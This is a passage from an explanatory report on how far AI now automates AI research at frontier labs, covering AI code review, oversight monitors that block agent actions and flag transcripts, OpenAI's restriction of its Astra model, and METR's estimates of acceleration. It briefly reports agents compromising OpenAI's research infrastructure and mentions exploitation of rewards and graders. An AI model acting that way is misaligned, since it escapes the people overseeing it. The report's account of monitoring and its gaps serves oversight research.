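The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 of the 129 moments, is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. The judge was shown the result of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have been biased towards Claude's answers. Anthropic used the second set to check for this. The low score there rules out a judge that nearly always picks Claude's answer, but not a milder bias.

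A model with worse judgement overall could still be useful as a second opinion. Its advice would help most when a researcher is about to make a wrong choice. But the researcher would have to recognise the better suggestion without knowing how the session ends, which takes the same judgement the test was meant to measure.

### Interventions and code review

Agents also need help while carrying out work that someone else has chosen. People intervened in more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Like Google DeepMind's count of instructions, OpenAI's figure doesn't show how much help each task needed.

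Over a year, Anthropic staff became steadily less likely to correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task, including on the most open-ended work. This is evidence that Claude completes individual tasks with less human intervention, but it doesn't show how much people have to check once the task is finished.

Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours to review eight times as much with the same care.

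An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. All of these bugs had reached users despite the checks in place at the time.

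The result is weaker evidence that the reviewer could replace people. It would have missed the other two thirds of the bugs, and the published figure doesn't include false alarms, which engineers would have to check. The test also used bugs in code written by Anthropic's engineers, while Claude writes most new code. A Claude reviewer may share the misunderstandings behind that code, as can happen when a model tests its own programs.

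Faults in training code may be even harder to catch, because they don't cause the kind of incident that website users notice. A test based on past incidents can't include a bug that never caused an incident anyone recognised.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing. By the first measure, Claude "leads" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, a figure that was widely reported.

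Anthropic rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

| Level of AI involvement, August 2026 | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
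|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | None of the work measured |
| AI leads | About 26% |
| AI collaborates | At least 64%, by subtraction |
| AI assists or has no part | Less than 10% |

To produce the figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

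A person can choose the project, write the instructions and reject the result while Claude leads the work in between, so the 26% doesn't mean that Claude chooses a quarter of Anthropic's research projects or causes a quarter of its progress. The rating also describes how a task gets done, so a routine data-cleaning job and an important experiment can receive the same rating. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a more serious risk, that AI will start to make consequential decisions such as which direction research should take. A rise in the share of work that Claude leads would not by itself show that this had happened.

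The share was below 1% in February, and part of its rapid growth since then may come from the cut-off between levels. If Claude already did most of the work in many categories under close direction, a modest improvement could move all of them from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months.

People directly inspect little of the agents' work, according to Anthropic's oversight figures. One monitoring system checks actions before agents carry them out and can block or change them. In August, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection. Human reviewers see only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

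Such a system lets a small team oversee a large amount of work, but a serious problem may never reach a person if the AI monitors give it a low priority. Chan and colleagues ask whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as the research accelerates. A company can't tell from counts of flagged transcripts unless it also estimates how many serious problems the monitors miss. It could get that estimate by having people inspect a random sample of transcripts as well.

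### Evaluations, training data and rewards

In Anthropic's weak-supervision study, people wrote the scoring rubric that determined which methods the agents kept. Writing it took far less work than the 800 hours of agent research. People can therefore keep a large influence over automated research while doing a small share of it. OpenAI also lists writing evaluations among its researchers' tasks.

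AI often applies the standards that people write. At Anthropic, Claude models judged which coding sessions succeeded, whether Claude or a researcher had chosen the better next step, and how much of the company's research Claude leads. Anthropic therefore relies on Claude to measure Claude's progress in automating the company's work. Having people grade a sample of the same cases and comparing the results would show how far Claude's judgments can be trusted.

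Much less is public about who approves training data and rewards. Toner and colleagues describe how an employee generated about a thousand training environments, but not who decided to train on them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and on reducing exploitation of weaknesses in rewards and graders. OpenAI did not say who designs or approves those rewards, or how much of the work agents do.

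The public evidence doesn't show whether a company has a person examine samples from every batch of training data or trains on anything that passes automatic checks. This gap is important because mistakes in data and rewards can change a model's weights.

### The restriction of Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case of people stopping part of the cycle. After the discovery on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company halted the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy.

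A second restriction followed from what Astra could do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Astra had not taken part in the July incident.

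OpenAI reached this conclusion after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, without waiting for proof that Astra met the definition. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

Much of the computing then moved to other models. OpenAI's figures imply that, within a week, Astra-class work fell from about a quarter to about a tenth of the reinforcement-learning computing the company analysed, while that total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing subject to new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

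OpenAI reported that the restriction still caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Many Astra workloads were also still paused, and safety and alignment work had priority for moving to the more secure environments.

People were therefore able to stop development work that used the company's strongest model, but experiments on other models continued. How much this slowed the next generation depends on how well those experiments could replace the halted work. If nothing can replace it, a pause of the same length causes a proportionally larger delay in a faster cycle. A two-week pause adds 14% to a 100-day generation and 31% to a 45-day one.

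OpenAI's new monitoring also has a rule for stopping individual runs. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

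By September 1, OpenAI had determined that Astra was a critical cybersecurity risk, the first model to receive that rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For the release, the company chose to limit access to the model's strongest cyber tools. Astra's safeguards can also stop legitimate work by mistake. If they flag an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review it, so customers do some of the checking. Flagged tasks run through the API stop instead.

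All of these were one company's decisions about its own model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Pre-training loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before post-training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve and arguing that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss an agent that had improved through better post-training or a better scaffold.

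### Who works, checks and decides at each stage

The table gives the most specific public evidence for each stage. Practices may differ between companies, and "people" can mean anyone from a single researcher to the company's leadership.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who checks it | Who decides | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | People, with little planning by agents | No public evidence | People | OpenAI, September 2026 |
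| Designing experiments | Agents, in one study | Scoring rubric that people wrote | People chose the problem | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Writing code | Mostly agents | Claude reviewer and engineers | Engineers direct the work | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Running and fixing experiments | Agents, often with human help | AI monitors and staff | Staff can pause flagged activity | OpenAI, August 2026; OpenAI, September 2026 |
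| Overseeing agents | AI monitors | People read about 50 flagged transcripts a week | A monitor can block actions automatically | IT之家, September 2026 |
| Interpreting results | People and agents | No public evidence | People judge which results to pursue | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Designing evaluations | People, in one study | No public evidence | People, in the same study | Anthropic, June 2026 |
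| Making training data and tasks | People and agents | Models filter some data | No public evidence | Toner and colleagues, 2026 |
| Designing rewards | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | OpenAI reported changes in August 2026, but not who made them |
| Allocating compute | No public evidence | No public evidence | People decide whether to scale up or pause | OpenAI, September 2026 |
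| Carrying out training runs | Software, with some debugging by agents | AI monitors, then staff | People | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Releasing the model | Company evaluators and experts | Government agencies and safety organisations, as planned for Astra | People | OpenAI, August 2026; OpenAI, September 2026 |

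## Measurements of whether AI progress has sped up

A company can give agents most of its coding, debugging and data work and still improve its models no faster than before. The extra code may add little, or another stage of development may hold up the rest. If gains at each stage do carry through to the next model, and that model speeds up the work again, models should eventually improve faster than they did in an earlier period. Measuring the pace of improvement therefore tests the whole cycle at once.

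Other things changed over the same period, so a speed-up in AI progress may not be due to coding agents alone. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Revenue pays for chips and staff, which would speed up progress even if agents contributed nothing. But some of that revenue comes from selling coding agents, so its effect on progress isn't wholly separate from theirs.

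New training methods can also change the pace. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One was METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this horizon has grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. Researchers developed the first reasoning models before agents wrote much of their code, so recursive improvement contributed little to the start of this acceleration.

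### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 5 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside measurement of one company's pace of AI progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

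Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes private benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

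Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index adds further uncertainty because capability has no natural unit. Whether five points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as five points lower down depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. METR varied this assumption and other parts of its analysis and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, with most of the alternatives fitting the data about equally well.

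The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Low earlier figures could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would have the same effect.

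### A jump or a lasting change

According to *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's earlier technical reports had suggested that a single exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview, caused a one-time jump. A jump can look like acceleration for a while. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one model adds six more, progress that year is 1.4 times the usual rate, but the next year's gain is 15 points again.

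Unreleased models help to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could place unreleased and public models on the same timeline. The newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9 with these models. He considers a one-time jump a defensible reading of the public models alone.

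Progress could also have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. The exercise was informal, but if both happened, Anthropic's current pace would be lower than the headline estimate.

Even a lasting change in the index may not carry over to research. The index mostly measures tasks with clear answers, while research often involves deciding which question to ask or whether to believe a surprising result. There is a similar gap in programming, where a March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*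 (2026) reported in its summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the limit to well-specified tasks.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current increase in the pace of AI progress. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.24 of the 0.3 increase.

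The guess is subjective and has substantial uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but causes other than AI remain possible, such as more staff or more computing for experiments. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

Interviewees differed on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, although they could see the company's data.

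Readers can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

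A doubled pace would also require a much larger uplift for individual researchers, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
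2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments does not speed up, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between four and nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter of 2026 is much lower, at 2.5. Under the assumptions in Cotra's first two steps, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Both estimates could be right if agents improved greatly between spring and October, or if they help a lot with work other than coding, which Kwa's figure excludes. Otherwise, either the acceleration is smaller than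 METR's central estimate or AI causes less of it.

### What a doubled pace implies about loop gain

Progress can be twice as fast without being able to sustain its own acceleration. When the loop gain, g, is below 1, the loop eventually multiplies the effect of outside additions, such as staff and chips, by 1/(1 − g). If the loop contributed almost nothing before October 2025 and those additions have grown steadily since, then

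g = 1 − 1/(pace due to AI, as a multiple of the old pace)

A pace of 1.8 corresponds to a loop gain of 0.44, and even a pace of 3 requires a gain of only 0.67. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar value, 0.56.

However, a loop with a gain above 1 would also reach a doubled pace before rising further. The formula applies only after the effects of each improvement have spread through later generations, which may take more than a year. Evidence that the pace keeps rising without faster growth in staff or compute would be more informative than a more precise estimate of the current pace.

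Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that gains in capability have increased the supply of research labour much more than he expected. He is less sure how far additional labour can substitute for compute. He thinks progress at twice the old rate rules out the strictest compute bottlenecks, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some algorithms may also be discoverable only as training runs get larger, which would slow progress if compute stopped growing.

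The last link, from research effort to better models, may also have become stronger, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time and the same effort produced larger improvements. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts AI's role in the acceleration should give more weight to this explanation. He treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with fixed compute.

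*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be some of the most useful evidence on loop gain.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

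In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he also linked it to the faster pace of releases. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he was using the term in its loose sense and did not claim that the loop runs by itself.

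Both statements can be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without making it faster than before. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so people alone would now make progress at 70% of the old rate. If AI contributes the other 30%, the capability index keeps rising at the old rate.

The October report and Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks also cover different periods. The report accompanied Argon, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, by November 18. The pace may have risen in that time, but the number of releases is poor evidence of this. The four models balance speed and depth differently, so a company could release all of them in five weeks without improving its best model any faster. Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks include no measure of pace, so they can't show whether the October finding still holds.

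The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic is harder to explain. The companies use different indexes and may compare the present with different periods. Anthropic may also have been progressing more slowly before it sped up, or its researchers may benefit more from their agents. METR examined Anthropic's data from inside the company, while Google DeepMind reported its own finding.

| Estimate | What it measures | Pace compared with before |
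|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | Anthropic's models, on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | The same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, pooled | Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay | Slope after a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 times |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Its own models, on its own index | No significant change |

### Discoveries that outsiders can count

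Public discoveries provide a measure that does not depend on company data. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR researchers Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026, using records from software security, mathematics and algorithm design. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and they warn that mistakes probably remain.

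Reports of software vulnerabilities rose most sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. At least 18 of the 39 were confirmed to have been found by AI. cURL, a tool for transferring data, had nine in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June, 15 of them linked to AI. But 12 of those 15 were low severity, and across the projects with severity ratings, serious vulnerabilities generally rose more slowly than minor ones. The number that attackers are known to have exploited also grew much less than the number disclosed, though exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

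In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers posted to a large public archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. Paper counts, like lines of code, measure volume, so Cunningham and Rush also looked at established lists of open problems. AI had helped solve three problems on these lists in 2026, which they considered weak evidence of acceleration. Solutions to a much longer list of problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, appear to have clearly accelerated, but they found it hard to construct a reliable historical baseline.

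The study found no clear acceleration in algorithm design, the area closest to the work of building models. It followed seven long-running efforts, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and software for scheduling and planning problems. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 chess rating points a year. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record by about 23%, which was not unusually large compared with past improvements. NanoGPT records became more regular after September 2025, and some entrants may have used AI without reporting it.

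Cunningham and Rush suggest several reasons why the fields differ. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, or the task may suit current models better. Some fields also have poor records, which makes an acceleration harder to detect.

Secrecy may matter most for AI research. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process that led to text generation becoming more than 15% more efficient. Such an improvement helps the company without appearing in any public contest. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, so outsiders may get less help than the company's own researchers. The seven series therefore don't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, but they do suggest that access to capable agents had not, by August, sped up every kind of optimisation with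 a clear score.

### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic has made the pace of progress part of its safety rules. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
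- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI research and development, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to register further improvement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described a similar difficulty in METR's evaluations of public models.

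METR also read the private version of the risk report, which was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but Brinsa reports that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

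METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets the policy and METR's assessment to mean that the company has already crossed it.

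The measurements can't settle this disagreement. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to detect. METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, also includes Anthropic's slow stretch, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A faster baseline would lower the multiple. But the last months of METR's period came after the release of Claude Code, so AI may already have been raising the baseline pace.

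The measurements are so uncertain that whether a threshold counts as crossed depends on how much evidence the company requires before it acts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability. A company that applied the same standard to the pace of AI progress would treat Anthropic's threshold as crossed, because METR's interval includes a twofold speedup.

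METR had also found problems in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It also criticised the report's staff survey, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

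### OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for AI self-improvement to GPT-6.2 Astra, in the model's system card. Unlike Anthropic's similar-sounding threshold, this rating is about what a model can do for researchers. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

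A company could meet that standard without making faster progress. If all the assistants' experiments had to wait for the same chips, researchers would have much more help but might still improve models at the old rate.

Pace is a criterion only at the framework's next level, Critical. A model reaches that level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for pace is lower than OpenAI's, at two times instead of five. A High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra does not imply that OpenAI has reached either threshold.

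## Surveys and forecasts by researchers

METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is a judgement, because nobody can observe what a research team would have done without its agents. The easiest substitute for that observation is to ask the researchers.

### What staff report about their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic considers the overall claim plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases or the subtleties of the question, and because METR has found that developers can overestimate AI's benefits.

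The meaning of a fourfold productivity gain is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a literal reading, in which Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into each hour without burning out. According to the post, a gain of that size would be reason to expect advanced AI much sooner.

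Respondents may also confuse speed with value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to complete experiments and an interactive dashboard in a 40-hour week, when each would have taken her 60 hours without it. She has done 120 hours of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much to the project as 10 hours of experiments, her week's output is worth 70 hours of unaided experiments, or 1.75 times as much as before. Anthropic tried to exclude such extra work from its poll by asking about projects that staff would have done anyway, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count it.

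Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. Some of the highest answers were probably exaggerated. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier overestimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

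### A survey used to rule out automation

Staff surveys can also understate what AI can do. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The answers were Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in that evidence.

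The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people who initially gave higher answers, which could lower the result but not raise it. It then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no evidence of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

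METR considered the sample size, the wording and the follow-ups minor issues. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and about calibration, meaning how well people's estimates match reality.

### Why METR doubts self-reports

The doubt about calibration comes from an experiment with early-2025 AI tools. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had cut their time by about a fifth, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points (METR, 2026).

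The slowdown finding is out of date, but the error in the developers' estimates is still relevant. METR knows of no other study that compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure.

Even so, the trial can't show how much to discount Anthropic's poll. A fourfold gain means doing the same work in 25% of the time. Adding the developers' error of 40 percentage points makes that 65%, a gain of about 1.5 times. But the error can also be treated as a ratio. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 leaves a gain of about 2.7, which is consistent with the conclusion of Kwa (2026) that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's researchers make the same error.

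METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and this time AI appeared to speed up their work.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

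Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result considerably. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length and AI saves 10% of the time on eight and 90% on two, the overall saving is 26%. If the developer withholds those two, the trial measures 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted for differences between tasks and developers and estimated a 20% speed-up, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

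METR had also cut the pay for the second trial from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. As agents become more useful, fewer people are willing to work without them, which makes such trials harder to run. Companies may therefore rely more on self-reports, even as those reports become harder to check.

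### Why experts disagree about how far automation will go

Even an accurate figure for uplift would not show how far automation can go. Toner and colleagues held a workshop in July 2025 partly to explore that question, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Among those with strong views, one group expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

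Besides the scenarios based on Amdahl's law and the expanding pie, the workshop report describes two in which AI automates a growing share of research. In one, an initial productivity boost of about 20% grows to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times, because faster research soon removes each remaining bottleneck. In the other, the extra research produces too little further progress, and capabilities level off even as automation increases. The two scenarios differ in whether the loop gain, g, rises above 1 and stays there.

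New evidence may not resolve the disagreement, because each group can explain results that seem to contradict its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could conclude that the models lacked general intelligence, while people who expect rapid progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon improve. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect rapid progress think it will help automate the rest. Sceptics reply that the automated tasks are the easiest to describe and check, so success with them is little evidence of how AI will do on the others.

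Participants also disagreed about whether AI that can automate AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected it to need new data, and often slow trial and error, in each new field.

The workshop report proposes three types of indicator.

| Type of indicator | Examples | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Broad capabilities | Handling long or poorly specified tasks, learning new skills while working | Hard to define; don't directly measure automation of AI research |
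| Benchmarks of AI research | Engineering, running experiments, generating ideas, setting strategy | Differ from real work; no known benchmarks for ideas or strategy at the time |
| Evidence from companies | Size of delegated tasks, spending, hiring, measured progress, researchers' impressions | Often late, inconsistent or secret |

Toner and colleagues rated three of these as both especially valuable and feasible to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of AI progress, and researchers' impressions. Anthropic's figures on delegated work and METR's assessment have since provided some of the missing company evidence.

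### The odds of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for probabilities on more precise questions in a pilot study published in August 2025. The experts had experience in AI research or forecasting, and the superforecasters had excellent records in general forecasting contests.

The main question was about effective compute, which combines growth in computing with improvements in algorithms. If a company doubles its computing and also halves the amount needed for a given level of performance, its effective compute quadruples. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

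| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without conditions | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

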